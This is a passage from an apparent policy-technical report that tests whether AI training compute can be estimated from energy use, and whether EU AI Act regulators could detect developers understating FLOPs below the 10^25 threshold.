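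BLOOM's training run allows a rough check of the A100 line. Its 384 GPUs drew between 109 kW and 154 kW in total while training, or 284 W to 400 W each, which corresponds to a utilisation of 23% to 50% on the line. BLOOM's actual utilisation of 32% falls within that range, but the range is not much narrower than the usual 20% to 60%.

To use the method, an outsider also needs to know the chip-hours to convert total energy into average power per chip. The same number of kilowatt-hours could come from many chips working lightly or a few working hard.

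### When the straight line fails

The line describes training that keeps the arithmetic units busy. It fails at a batch size of 1, where the A100 mostly waited for memory and the other chips behaved the same way. Utilisation was below 1.3% on all six GPUs, 36 to 72 times lower than at a batch size of 128, but power fell by at most half. Most of the GPUs still drew around 60% of what they drew at 128, and the L4 drew 90%.

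Enskat and Wiesner conclude that such workloads need a measurement of memory traffic as well as power. They expect the same problem when a model generates text one token at a time, and the power readings from Olmo 3's reinforcement learning are consistent with this.

Fitting a separate line for each number format and batch size cut the average power error to about 1%. By the same arithmetic, the A100's FLOP error would fall to less than 3%. But the outsider would need to know the format and batch size, and someone would need to have tested the same chip with those settings. Enskat and Wiesner also measured the 1% error on the data they used to fit the lines, so it would probably be larger for new workloads.

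The study was also limited to models with at most about 3 billion parameters and to jobs on a single GPU, so it includes none of the time that chips in a cluster spend exchanging results. Enskat and Wiesner used a slower version of the attention calculation than most developers do, though they expect the straight-line relationship to hold with faster versions.

### Estimating FLOPs from power on two small machines

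Two experiments in 2026 estimated FLOPs directly from power and compared the estimates with exact counts. Both used the same idea as the straight line:

FLOPs = (energy above idle − fixed overhead) ÷ energy per FLOP

The fixed overhead is the extra power a running job draws regardless of how much arithmetic it does, multiplied by the job's duration. The experimenter found the overhead and the energy per FLOP by running workloads with known FLOP counts, then tested the estimator on other workloads.

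The first machine was a Jetson Orin Nano, a single-board computer that NVIDIA sells for small projects. The estimates were off by an average of 4.5% across 21 workloads. The second machine had two V100s, the chip OpenAI used for GPT-3, and ran 88 small training workloads ten times each. Two thirds of the workloads were used for calibration and the rest to test the result.

| Estimator on the two V100s | Median error |
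| --- | --- |
| Power, memory activity and traffic between the chips | 15.1% |
| Power alone | 12.9% |
| Small neural network using all three | 10.4% |

Adding memory activity and traffic to the simple formula made its estimates worse, so on this machine power provided most of the useful information. The neural network did slightly better because it could fit nonlinear relationships.

These errors are smaller than the 20% to 35% from Enskat and Wiesner's data for three reasons. The calibration was specific to this pair of chips and to 16-bit arithmetic, while Enskat and Wiesner's lines mix three formats. The experimenter also kept only workloads in which the GPUs were active at least 80% of the time, which excludes many of the cases where power doesn't track arithmetic. Finally, these errors are medians, which don't reflect the worst cases, and the simple formula with all three inputs was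 off by more than 20% on many workloads.

The Commission asks developers for estimates accurate to within 30%. An error of 10% to 13% would meet that standard if it carried over to a real cluster, but nobody has shown that it does. The test workloads used random text and ran on two chips in one machine, which lose far less time to communication than thousands of chips spread over a building. The error also grew on workloads designed to mislead the estimator.

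### Checking software meters against a wall meter

Many developers get their energy figures from software. CodeCarbon, a popular tool, reads the power sensors built into a computer's processors while a program runs. In *Ground-Truthing AI Energy Consumption*, Fischer (2025) tested it against an electricity meter plugged in between a workstation and the wall socket. He recorded the meter's display with a camera while running 30 image classifiers and 20 language models on an NVIDIA RTX 4090.

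CodeCarbon's power readings were always too low, and its energy estimates were off by up to 40%. The tool leaves out power supply losses, cooling and any component without a sensor. Its energy errors tended to grow with model size.

Fischer also tested the simpler method behind Meta's Llama figures, which multiplies running time by a fixed power rating. It overestimated energy use for small models and underestimated it for large ones. The largest measured draw was 534 W, nearly twice the 300 W that the method assumed for the GPU. Meta's figures are probably more accurate than these estimates because they cover only the GPUs.

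A developer that published a CodeCarbon reading as its servers' full energy could therefore make a legitimate run look suspicious. If the reading was 40% too low, the ceiling would also be 40% too low, and a run with a true position of 33% would appear at 55%. A run at 40% would appear at 67%, above the working range.

Fischer tested only already trained models on one workstation, so the 40% may not apply to training on large servers. The sensors inside the GPUs seem to be less of a problem. Enskat and Wiesner compared the built-in sensors of two NVIDIA GPUs with external meters on the whole machine and found an almost perfectly linear relationship. The readings differed by a constant amount, which Enskat and Wiesner attribute to the base power of the rest of the machine.

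The usual way to estimate chip energy from server energy assumes that the chips use a fixed percentage of the server's power. If the gap between server power and chip power is constant in training servers, the chips' percentage would rise as they work harder, so it would be more accurate to measure the server's base power once and subtract it.

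## How wide are the ranges, and how often do they contain the disclosed figure?

The working range contains the disclosed FLOP count for 24 of the 33 runs tested, or 73%. For the other nine, the disclosed count falls below the range. The range spans a factor of three when the chips' energy is known, and a factor of about 3.4 to 5.6 when an outsider has only the site's electricity use.

The table groups the runs by whether the developer recorded power during the run ("measured") or multiplied chip time by a power figure from elsewhere ("assumed"). Where a developer published no FLOP total, the table uses 6 × parameters × tokens.

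| Run | Year | Chip | Energy figure | Ceiling (FLOPs) | Working range (FLOPs) | FLOPs | Position | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| T5 | 2019 | TPU v3 | Measured | 1.2 × 10^23 | 2.4 × 10^22 to 7.2 × 10^22 | 4.05 × 10^22 | 34% | Inside |
| Meena | 2019 | TPU v3 | Measured | 3.3 × 10^23 | 6.7 × 10^22 to 2.0 × 10^23 | 1.12 × 10^23 | 34% | Inside |
| GShard | 2020 | TPU v3 | Measured | 3.5 × 10^22 | 6.9 × 10^21 to 2.1 × 10^22 | 1.33 × 10^22 | 38% | Inside |
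| Switch Transformer | 2020 | TPU v3 | Measured | 2.5 × 10^23 | 5.1 × 10^22 to 1.5 × 10^23 | 8.22 × 10^22 | 32% | Inside |
| GLaM | 2021 | TPU v4 | Measured | 5.8 × 10^23 | 1.2 × 10^23 to 3.5 × 10^23 | 1.6 × 10^23 | 28% | Inside |
| OLMo 7B | 2024 | A100 | Measured | 2.9 × 10^23 | 5.8 × 10^22 to 1.8 × 10^23 | 8.4 × 10^22 | 29% | Inside |
| OLMo 2 7B | 2025 | H100 | Measured | 6.7 × 10^23 | 1.3 × 10^23 to 4.0 × 10^23 | 1.7 × 10^23 | 25% | Inside |
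| OLMo 2 13B | 2025 | H100 | Measured | 1.3 × 10^24 | 2.6 × 10^23 to 7.8 × 10^23 | 4.4 × 10^23 | 33% | Inside |
| Olmo 3 7B | 2025 | H100 | Measured | 7.4 × 10^23 | 1.5 × 10^23 to 4.4 × 10^23 | 2.5 × 10^23 | 34% | Inside |
| Olmo 3 32B | 2025 | H100 | Measured | 3.5 × 10^24 | 6.9 × 10^23 to 2.1 × 10^24 | 1.2 × 10^24 | 33% | Inside |
| OLMo, 20 million parameters | 2025 | H100 | Measured | 3.6 × 10^21 | 7.1 × 10^20 to 2.1 × 10^21 | 2.0 × 10^20 | 6% | Below |
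| OLMo, 60 million | 2025 | H100 | Measured | 5.1 × 10^21 | 1.0 × 10^21 to 3.1 × 10^21 | 6.1 × 10^20 | 12% | Below |
| OLMo, 150 million | 2025 | H100 | Measured | 1.0 × 10^22 | 2.0 × 10^21 to 6.1 × 10^21 | 1.5 × 10^21 | 15% | Below |
| OLMo, 300 million | 2025 | H100 | Measured | 2.1 × 10^22 | 4.3 × 10^21 to 1.3 × 10^22 | 3.1 × 10^21 | 14% | Below |
| OLMo, 700 million | 2025 | H100 | Measured | 3.4 × 10^22 | 6.8 × 10^21 to 2.0 × 10^22 | 7.1 × 10^21 | 21% | Inside |
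| OLMo, 1 billion | 2025 | H100 | Measured | 1.3 × 10^23 | 2.5 × 10^22 to 7.6 × 10^22 | 1.8 × 10^22 | 14% | Below |
| OLMoE, 1 billion active | 2025 | H100 | Measured | 2.3 × 10^23 | 4.6 × 10^22 to 1.4 × 10^23 | 3.0 × 10^22 | 13% | Below |
| OPT-175B | 2022 | A100 | Rated | 9.1 × 10^23 | 1.8 × 10^23 to 5.5 × 10^23 | 3.15 × 10^23 | 35% | Inside |
| BLOOM | 2022 | A100 | Rated | 1.2 × 10^24 | 2.4 × 10^23 to 7.3 × 10^23 | 3.9 × 10^23 | 32% | Inside |
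| LLaMA-7B | 2023 | A100 | Rated | 9.3 × 10^22 | 1.9 × 10^22 to 5.6 × 10^22 | 4.0 × 10^22 | 43% | Inside |
| LLaMA-13B | 2023 | A100 | Rated | 1.5 × 10^23 | 3.0 × 10^22 to 9.1 × 10^22 | 7.8 × 10^22 | 51% | Inside |
| LLaMA-33B | 2023 | A100 | Rated | 6.0 × 10^23 | 1.2 × 10^23 to 3.6 × 10^23 | 2.7 × 10^23 | 46% | Inside |
| LLaMA-65B | 2023 | A100 | Rated | 1.1 × 10^24 | 2.3 × 10^23 to 6.9 × 10^23 | 5.5 × 10^23 | 48% | Inside |
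| Llama 2 7B | 2023 | A100 | Rated | 2.1 × 10^23 | 4.1 × 10^22 to 1.2 × 10^23 | 8.4 × 10^22 | 41% | Inside |
| Llama 2 13B | 2023 | A100 | Rated | 4.1 × 10^23 | 8.3 × 10^22 to 2.5 × 10^23 | 1.6 × 10^23 | 38% | Inside |
| Llama 2 34B | 2023 | A100 | Rated | 1.2 × 10^24 | 2.3 × 10^23 to 7.0 × 10^23 | 4.1 × 10^23 | 35% | Inside |
| Llama 2 70B | 2023 | A100 | Rated | 1.9 × 10^24 | 3.9 × 10^23 to 1.2 × 10^24 | 8.4 × 10^23 | 43% | Inside |
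| Llama 3.1 405B | 2024 | H100 | Rated | 1.0 × 10^26 | 2.1 × 10^25 to 6.3 × 10^25 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 36% | Inside |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2024 | H100 | Rated | 5.2 × 10^24 | 1.0 × 10^24 to 3.1 × 10^24 | 7.2 × 10^23 | 14% | Below |
| LaMDA | 2022 | TPU v3 | Assumed | 6.4 × 10^23 | 1.3 × 10^23 to 3.8 × 10^23 | 3.55 × 10^23 | 55% | Inside |
| Apertus 70B | 2025 | GH200 | Assumed | 2.5 × 10^25 | 5.1 × 10^24 to 1.5 × 10^25 | 6.74 × 10^24 | 27% | Inside |
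| Lucie 7B | 2024 | H100 | Average of all jobs | 1.2 × 10^24 | 2.4 × 10^23 to 7.2 × 10^23 | 1.3 × 10^23 | 11% | Below |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | V100 | Back-calculated | 1.8 × 10^24 | 3.5 × 10^23 to 1.1 × 10^24 | 3.14 × 10^23 | 18% | Below |

Lucie's position is higher than the 8% calculated earlier because its developers' own paper gives a larger token count.

### Coverage

Six of the nine misses are for models with at most a billion active parameters, which are too small to need regulation. Excluding all seven models of that size raises coverage to 88%.

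| Group | Inside | Positions | Median position |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All runs | 24 of 33 (73%) | 6% to 55% | 33% |
| Without the seven small models | 23 of 26 (88%) | 11% to 55% | 34% |
| Measured energy | 11 of 17 (65%) | 6% to 38% | 28% |
| Measured energy, without the small models | 10 of 10 | 25% to 38% | 33% |
| The same, with FLOPs from separate records | 6 of 6 | 25% to 34% | 31% |

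The ten larger runs with measured energy are the best evidence for the method. Their positions differ by a factor of only 1.5, half the width of the working range, even though they cover four kinds of chip and six years. The last row leaves out Google's four TPU v3 models, whose FLOP and energy totals are based on the same count of chip-days.

Even if all ten of ten ranges contain the disclosed figure, the true rate could be well below 100%. If each run's figure independently had a probability p of falling inside its range, all n would do so with probability p^n. The lowest p that would produce a perfect score at least 5% of the time is therefore 0.05^(1/n), which is 61% for six runs, 74% for ten and 78% for 12. The same reasoning gives a lower limit of 73% for 23 out of 26.

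Those limits assume that the runs are independent, but 29 of the 33 come from three developers, with 12 from the Allen Institute for AI, 11 from Meta and six from Google. The ten best runs come from two of these developers. Each developer reuses its software, servers and way of measuring power, so a second run from the same developer adds less information than the first.

Statisticians adjust for this by dividing the number of runs by 1 + (m − 1) × r, where m is the number of runs in each group and r is how similar runs in a group are, from 0 to 1. If r were 0.5, the ten runs would count as 3.3 independent runs, and the lower limit on coverage would fall from 74% to 41%. If runs from the same laboratory were all alike (r = 1), the limit would be 22%. Nobody knows the right value of r, but the tests can't establish high coverage for a developer whose runs aren't in the table.

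### Would a different range work better?

The 20% to 60% utilisation range is based on what is usual in language-model training, not on these runs. A narrower range would give more precise estimates but could contain the disclosed figure less often, and a wider range would do the opposite.

| Range of positions | High ÷ low | All 33 runs | 26 larger runs | 10 larger runs with measured energy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
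| 10% to 60% | 6 | 32 | 26 | 10 |
| 20% to 60% | 3 | 24 | 23 | 10 |
| 25% to 50% | 2 | 21 | 21 | 10 |
| 30% to 50% | 1.7 | 17 | 17 | 7 |

A range of 25% to 50% would be a third narrower and lose only two of the larger runs, but a range chosen after seeing the results will probably do worse on new runs. The lower limit matters more than the upper one. No run in the table is above 55%, so reducing the upper limit to 55% would add no misses, while reducing the lower limit to 10% would recover eight of the nine existing misses.

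Seven results depend on the assumptions about power draw and running time discussed earlier. Other assumptions would put the disclosed figures for T5, Meena, GShard and Switch Transformer above their ranges, those for GLaM and OPT below, and the one for GPT-3 inside. The ranges therefore contain the disclosed figure for 18 to 25 of the 33 runs, depending on the assumptions.

### The width at three levels of knowledge

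Olmo 3 32B is a useful example because its developers reported its GPU-hours, its recorded GPU energy and an estimate of the site's total energy. An outsider who saw only the site figure of 1,422,705 kWh would have to guess the chip, the PUE, the chips' share of server energy, how hard the chips ran and how much power they drew. The table uses the same ranges for these inputs as the hypothetical A100 run earlier. For an unknown chip, it allows anything from a V100 to an H100 in 16-bit arithmetic.

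| What the outsider knows | Likely range (FLOPs) | High ÷ low | High ÷ low if every error pushes the same way |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Site electricity | 3.3 × 10^23 to 1.8 × 10^24 | 5.6 | 24 |
| Site electricity and chip type | 7.8 × 10^23 to 2.6 × 10^24 | 3.4 | 7 |
| Chip type, chip energy and utilisation | 1.1 × 10^24 to 1.6 × 10^24 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

The model's count of about 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP is inside all three ranges. The last row shows how wide the range is, but it doesn't test whether the range contains the count, because the 31% utilisation was derived from the FLOP count itself.

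Knowing the type of chip narrows the likely range only from a factor of 5.6 to 3.4. Someone who knows roughly when the run took place can often rule out the older chips. If only the A100 and H100 are possible, the factor is 3.9. It rises to almost 10 if the V100 is also possible and the H100s might have been using 8-bit arithmetic.

Better information about the data centre's PUE would barely narrow the ranges. The table assumes a PUE between 1.1 and 1.4, but Patterson and colleagues put the American average at 1.59 in 2020. Allowing values up to 1.7 widens the middle row only from 3.4 to 3.5. Most of the remaining width comes from utilisation.

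In the last row, the only unknown is how much power the chips drew compared with their rating. Knowing the GPU-hours would remove this unknown but would also make the energy figure unnecessary.

### Why nine runs missed

Low utilisation explains most of the misses, including those for the six smallest models and GPT-3. In *LLMCarbon*, a paper on predicting the carbon emissions of language models, Faiz, Kaneda and colleagues (2023) suggest a reason for GPT-3's low utilisation. They cite earlier work in which 1,500 V100s, the best number for a model of GPT-3's size, reached 47% of their peak rate. They attribute GPT-3's 19.7% to spreading the work over 10,000 V100s. This is plausible, but the 10,000 is only inferred from a press release. Meta's XLM, a much smaller language model that Faiz and colleagues also examined, reached 21% on V100s.

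*The Lucie-7B LLM and the Lucie Training Dataset* (2025), the developers' own paper, reports that Lucie 7B's main training phase processed 3.1 trillion tokens, not 2.3 trillion, in about 500,000 GPU-hours. The two later phases were tiny. These figures give 1.3 × 10^23 FLOPs and a utilisation of about 7%. The difference in token counts explains part of the shortfall, but not most of it.

The paper also makes repeated work an unlikely explanation, since its developers saw no instability during training and never had to intervene. Slow training fits better. They split the model across 16 chips and ran 32 copies of it, with up to 1,024 text sequences in each batch, or at most two per chip. They had found that larger batches ran faster but made the model learn more slowly for the same amount of data. They chose how to split the model by testing on 8 to 128 A100s, but the real run used 512 H100s,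 which are faster. With so little work at a time, each H100 probably spent many of its hours waiting for other chips.

Llama 3.1 8B is the only miss that probably comes from counting energy used for other work. BLOOM shows how large this effect can be. Le Scao and colleagues estimate that its final run caused about 37% of the project's emissions, with the rest coming from intermediate models, evaluation and similar work. If energy divides the same way, using the whole project's energy would lower BLOOM's position from 32% to 12%, outside the range.

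Differences in how FLOPs were counted changed where runs fell within the range, but did not by themselves put any run outside it. Counting recomputation would raise BLOOM from 32% to 43% and OPT from 35% to 47%. These changes are smaller than the threefold width of the range, but about as large as the whole spread among the ten best runs.

### Checks in the opposite direction

Several researchers have predicted energy or carbon emissions from FLOPs and compared their predictions with published figures. This is the same calculation in reverse, so their errors should indicate how well the method works.

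Faiz and colleagues' carbon model predicts emissions within 8.2% of the published figures for five AI models. It calculates FLOPs as 6 × parameters × tokens, then divides by the number of chips, their peak rate and their utilisation to get the training time. It multiplies that time by power, PUE and the grid's carbon intensity to get emissions.

However, the utilisation, power, PUE and carbon intensity came from the same papers as the emissions, so these inputs cancel out and the test only compares the simple FLOP formula with the published FLOP total.

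| Model | 6 × parameters × tokens | Published FLOPs | Difference | Error in predicted emissions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3 | 3.15 × 10^23 | 3.14 × 10^23 | +0.3% | +0.3% |
| GShard | 1.38 × 10^22 | 1.33 × 10^22 | +3.8% | +3.8% |
| Switch Transformer | 8.89 × 10^22 | 8.22 × 10^22 | +8.2% | +8.2% |
| XLM | 2.31 × 10^22 | 2.39 × 10^22 | −3.3% | −3.5% |

For four of the five models, the errors in emissions match the errors in FLOPs almost exactly. The exception is T5, which has a different architecture. The exercise therefore validates the FLOP formula but doesn't test the conversion between FLOPs and energy. If Faiz and colleagues had used the 47% utilisation that they consider achievable for GPT-3, they would have underestimated the energy by a factor of 2.4.

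The Switch Transformer result also depends on which parameters are counted. The prediction uses 7.41 billion, the count for the ordinary model on which Switch Transformer is based. Using Patterson and colleagues' figure of 0.1% of 1.5 trillion parameters, or 1.5 billion, would make the prediction 78% too low.

The same validation includes an older calculator, mlco2, whose predictions are 69% to 132% too high. Faiz and colleagues attribute this to its assumption that chips always run at peak speed and power. Patterson and colleagues ran a similar comparison in 2021 with two online calculators. One gave 0.53 to 1.64 times the emissions they had calculated, and the other gave 0.91 to 2.42 times. Each calculator's results therefore span a factor of about three, as wide as the working range, though part of that spread comes from the carbon intensity of the grid.

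The largest comparison, in *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising*, covers 119 models in Epoch AI's database with enough information to calculate GPU-hours in two ways: from the training time and number of chips, and from the FLOP count divided by the chip's peak rate. Utilisation, the second figure divided by the first, was between 10% and 100% for 84% of the models, a much wider range than 20% to 60%. The researchers treated the other 19 models as anomalies.

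They think these anomalies are harmless. Many are fine-tuned models, whose FLOP count includes training the original model but whose GPU-hours cover only the fine-tuning. For others, Epoch AI had estimated the FLOPs using a different peak rate for the same chip. The second explanation means that some FLOP counts in the database were calculated from hardware data, so they would agree with the GPU-hours even if they were wrong.

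For the remaining 100 models, a straight line fitted to the logarithms explains 98% of the variation and implies an average utilisation of 27%. The 98% is a poor guide to the error on individual models, because GPU-hours vary so much between small and large runs that even a twofold error on each model would hardly change it. The researchers didn't publish the spread of the 100 utilisations, which would have been the most useful figure for setting a working range. They tested averages of 20% and 35%, but the total hardly changed because more than half of their estimates use reported GPU-hours and don't depend on the assumed average.

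Their check against published emissions is no stronger. They overestimated BLOOM's emissions by a factor of three to four, and the reference value for GPT-4 comes from an outsider's article, not from OpenAI.

Wang, Ming and colleagues (2026), in *Hugging Carbon*, apply the approach to 5,227 popular models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. They estimate total training emissions of about 60,000 tonnes, give or take 24,000. Where a developer published neither emissions nor energy, they start from FLOPs:

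Chip energy = FLOPs × rated power ÷ peak rate × time factor

Their full formula includes utilisation twice, once to reduce the power draw and once to lengthen the run, and the two cancel. This assumes that a chip's power draw falls in exact proportion to its speed, which the laboratory measurements contradict. Only the time factor, which they introduce to cover restarts, debugging and warm-up, can then make up the difference, and it would have to be about 3.1 to reproduce BLOOM's rated energy.

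### Which developers disclose enough to test?

The 33 runs are not a random sample. The 15% of models in Epoch AI's database that list both training time and number of chips tend to be better documented. Developers reported both for a third of the entries that Epoch AI labels "Confident" and 5% of those labelled "Unknown". Disclosure is much rarer among models in general. Wang and colleagues found that fewer than 0.2% of Hugging Face repositories use the carbon emissions field, which the site has offered since 2022.

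If 15% of models can be tested and the ranges contain the disclosed compute for 88% of those, the ranges could be right for anywhere from 13% to 98% of all models, depending on the ones that can't be tested. The true share is unlikely to be near either extreme, because competing developers buy similar chips and have similar reasons to use them well.

The direction of the bias is hard to predict. Developers may publish their GPU-hours because they are proud of their efficiency, which would make the tested positions too high. They may also leave out the messy parts of a run. *Apertus* describes its 6 million GPU-hours as an underestimate that excludes failures, downtime and early performance problems. Its 5 GWh is the energy a clean repeat of the run would take, not the energy the developers used. The range would probably cover fewer runs if everyone reported everything. The Allen Institute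 for AI comes closest to reporting everything, and the range misses half of its 12 runs, compared with three of the other 21, though the difference is mostly because the institute included its small models.

On the other hand, many of the open developers are universities and public research groups with limited time on shared machines. A company spending hundreds of millions of dollars on a run has more engineers and more reason to tune it, so its position might be higher than the typical 33%.

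The sample is also thin for the largest runs and newest chips, which matter most. Only Llama 3.1 405B is above the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOPs, and nobody metered its energy. No run uses a chip newer than the H100's generation. *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), a set of outside notes on Meta's next series of models, repeats Meta's figures of 5.0 million H100 GPU-hours for Scout and 2.38 million for Maverick, which trained on roughly 40 trillion and 22 trillion tokens. Both models would fall inside the range if each token used between 15 and 38 billion parameters. But the token counts are approximate, and some of the computing was used for data other than text, so the comparison is too rough to add to the table.

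## Could the check expose an understated FLOP count today?

A regulator could expose a FLOP count understated by a factor of more than about 1.5 to 3, but only if the energy figure comes from someone other than the developer. The European Commission can ask developers for most of the figures the check needs, but it would then be comparing one set of a developer's records with another.

The tests so far have used FLOP counts that nobody has reason to doubt, and most of those counts passed. The check is useful only if false counts fail it.

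### A false claim at the EU threshold

Suppose a developer trains a model with 2.0 × 10^25 FLOPs, twice the EU threshold, on H100s running at 50% utilisation. The run takes 11.2 million GPU-hours, or about 7,900 MWh of chip energy at rated power. That energy gives a ceiling of 4.0 × 10^25 FLOPs and a working range of 0.8 × 10^25 to 2.4 × 10^25.

The developer claims 0.99 × 10^25 FLOPs, just under the threshold. The claim's position is 25%, so it passes the check. That position doesn't look odd, because OLMo 2 7B has the same one.

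How far a developer can understate depends on its true utilisation, u. If the chips draw their rated power, the ceiling is the true count divided by u, and the lowest claim that passes is 20% of the ceiling:

Lowest passing claim = true count × 0.2 ÷ u

Largest undetected understatement = u ÷ 0.2

| True utilisation | Largest undetected understatement | Largest run that could pass as 10^25 FLOPs |
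| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | none | 1.0 × 10^25 |
| 30% | 1.5 times | 1.5 × 10^25 |
| 40% | 2 times | 2.0 × 10^25 |
| 50% | 2.5 times | 2.5 × 10^25 |
| 60% | 3 times | 3.0 × 10^25 |

Efficient developers can understate their FLOPs the most without detection, and they are likely to train the largest models. If the energy is metered, the run's true position replaces u in the formula. Chips that run at 50% utilisation and draw 90% of their rated power have a position of 56% (50/90), which raises the largest undetected understatement to a factor of 2.8. An outsider with only a site's electricity bill could miss a larger understatement. For Olmo 3 32B, the low end of the likely range estimated from site electricity alone is 3.6 times below the true count.

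The runs already tested give an idea of how often an understated FLOP count would fail the check. The table shows the results for the 26 larger runs after dividing each FLOP count by the same factor.

| Counts divided by | Runs that still pass, of 26 |
| --- | --- |
| 1 (as disclosed) | 23 |
| 1.5 | 19 |
| 2 | 7 |
| 2.5 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 |

Of the 26 runs, 19 would fail if their developers had halved their FLOP counts, but three fail even with the counts as disclosed. If a regulator believes that one developer in 20 halves its count, a failed test would raise the probability that a given developer did so from 5% to about 25%. That justifies asking questions, but it isn't proof. A developer that knew the test's limits would also avoid detection more often than these figures suggest, because it would choose a claim that just passes.

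### What utilisation logs would add

Erben and colleagues consider GPU utilisation logs for the whole run a core requirement for a hardware-based count. They would accept averages for very large clusters, because individual logs would be unwieldy and hardware fails often, about every 30 minutes in a cluster of 100,000 GPUs.

If a regulator knew the true utilisation to within a fraction t, the largest understatement that could go undetected would be a factor of 1 ÷ (1 − t), whatever the utilisation was.

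| Error in the utilisation figure | Largest undetected understatement | Lowest passing claim for the 2.0 × 10^25 run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 1.1 times | 1.8 × 10^25 |
| 20% | 1.25 times | 1.6 × 10^25 |
| 30% | 1.4 times | 1.4 × 10^25 |

Even the least accurate log in the table would expose the false claim of 0.99 × 10^25 FLOPs. These figures assume that the regulator knows the GPU-hours. If it knew only the metered chip energy, uncertainty about the chips' power draw could add another factor of up to 1.4.

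Logged utilisation usually depends on the model's operation count, so a developer that understated its model's size by half would also halve its logged utilisation. In the example, the log would show 25%, which matches the false claim. A log of the share of time the chips were busy would show nearly 100% whether or not the claim was true.

Power readings probably wouldn't expose an understated FLOP count either. Olmo 3's H100s drew about 90% of their rated power during pretraining at roughly 30% utilisation, so chips running at 50% could draw little more. A regulator would need records that are harder to fake consistently, such as the raw training logs together with the model's weights.

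### The proposal from the Joint Research Centre's study

Erben and colleagues propose comparing several FLOP counts for the same run. The provider would already have to submit a hardware-based and a model-based count. If the two counts differed by more than tenfold, or didn't match other information from the provider, the regulator would treat that as evidence of non-compliance. It could also request the inputs behind each count.

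The regulator could then add its own energy-based count. Erben and colleagues suggest taking the energy data from the Act's technical documentation or from companies' environmental reports, if the data are detailed enough.

The tenfold limit applies to the provider's own two counts, and Erben and colleagues give no separate limit for the energy-based count. If a regulator applied the tenfold limit to that count too and assumed 40% utilisation, any claimed FLOP count above 4% of the ceiling would pass.

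| Lowest position that passes | Honest runs that would fail, of 33 | Largest undetected understatement at 50% utilisation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 9 | 2.5 times |
| 10% | 1 | 5 times |
| 4% (a tenfold gap) | 0 | 12.5 times |

The tenfold limit would not wrongly flag any honest developer tested here, but a developer could report a run of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOPs as below 10^25 without being flagged.

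Their suggestion that providers report the harmonic mean of the two counts makes this worse. Suppose the developer in the example reports an honest hardware-based count of 2.0 × 10^25 and a false model-based count of 0.66 × 10^25. The gap is only threefold, but the harmonic mean is 0.99 × 10^25, just below the threshold. With a full tenfold gap, the harmonic mean is 18% of the larger count, so a run of up to 5.5 × 10^25 FLOPs could come out below the threshold. One falsely low count would reduce an arithmetic mean less.

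A more basic weakness is that a provider can falsify all its figures together. If the developer in the example also halved its reported GPU-hours and energy, the position would stay at 50% and nothing would look wrong. Erben and colleagues think that comparing different providers' figures would help but wouldn't give complete assurance.

Cloud companies are one independent source, because they know which chips a customer rented and for how long. Erben and colleagues note that this gives only an upper limit on the size of a run, and that a determined developer could split its work among several companies. About 75% of data centres are outside Europe, and some AI developers belong to a cloud company or are closely tied to one.

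People inside the company could also expose an understated count. In their survey of ways to verify AI agreements, Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes and staff interviews relatively simple and ready to use, though it is unclear how well they would work. They expect that states could get around monitoring based on chips and sensors until substantial further research is done.

Even if the meter reading is genuine, a developer could admit to the full 7,900 MWh and falsely attribute half of it to experiments, which the official count leaves out. The claim would be plausible because experiments can use more energy than the final run, as they did for Olmo 3. The regulator would need records of individual jobs to disprove it.

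### What developers must document, and who can see it

Annex XI of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document the computing resources and time used for training, as well as energy consumption, which they may estimate. Some open-source models are exempt unless they pose systemic risk.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter* (2025) is part of a voluntary code that providers can sign to help demonstrate compliance. Its *Model Documentation Form* covers most of the information an energy-based check needs.

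| Quantity | What the provider records | Minimum precision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model size | Total parameters | Two significant figures |
| Training data | Number of tokens, images or other units | Two significant figures |
| Training time | Calendar days, and days of use for each type of chip | One significant figure |
| Training compute | FLOPs, measured or estimated | Two significant figures |
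| Training energy | MWh, measured or estimated | Two significant figures |

The form gives chip time to one significant figure, so an entry of 1 × 10^5 H100-days could stand for anything from 95,000 to almost 150,000. The form also has no separate entry for the number format, the number of active parameters, or whether the energy figure covers the chips, the servers or the whole site. Providers could explain these in the methodology boxes, where the recommended length for energy is 100 words. If a cloud or hardware company hasn't supplied the necessary information, the provider can enter "N/A" for energy.

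Providers don't have to publish these figures, though the code encourages signatories to consider it. Signatories give them to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, only when it asks. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose and cover only what the office strictly needs. National authorities can get the FLOP count only to the nearest order of magnitude, and companies that build products on the model don't receive the compute or energy figures. All recipients must keep the information confidential.

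The notification rules are stricter. A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that its model has crossed or will cross 10^25 FLOPs. The Commission expects providers to estimate the total before the main training run starts, and to report it to two significant figures with a description of the method. But a developer that understates its total as 0.99 × 10^25 FLOPs would not file a notification. The false count would stay in its own files until the AI Office asked for it, so the office would need some other reason to be suspicious.

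The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate models and order a provider to withdraw a model from the market. It can also impose fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

A false FLOP count wouldn't necessarily exempt a model from the extra duties, because the Commission can classify a model as posing systemic risk based on its capabilities or impact, whatever its training compute.

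The energy figures may become more useful. MLex's *AI model providers asked to contribute to EU study on energy consumption* (2026) reports that the Commission asked developers in April 2026 for input to a study of AI's energy use. Digital Watch's *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement* says the answers will contribute to a framework for measuring energy under the Act. Requiring developers to meter the chips' energy and keep the readings would help a FLOP check far more than the present choice, which lets them either measure or estimate.

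California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, sets its threshold at 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's. Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count toward the total. Developers above the threshold have to publish a report when they release a new model, but it doesn't have to include the FLOP count or the energy used. Understatement works the same way at this scale, so a developer could report a run of 2.5 × 10^26 FLOPs at 50% utilisation as one of 10^26 without the check exposing it.

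### DeepSeek-V3 and 8-bit arithmetic

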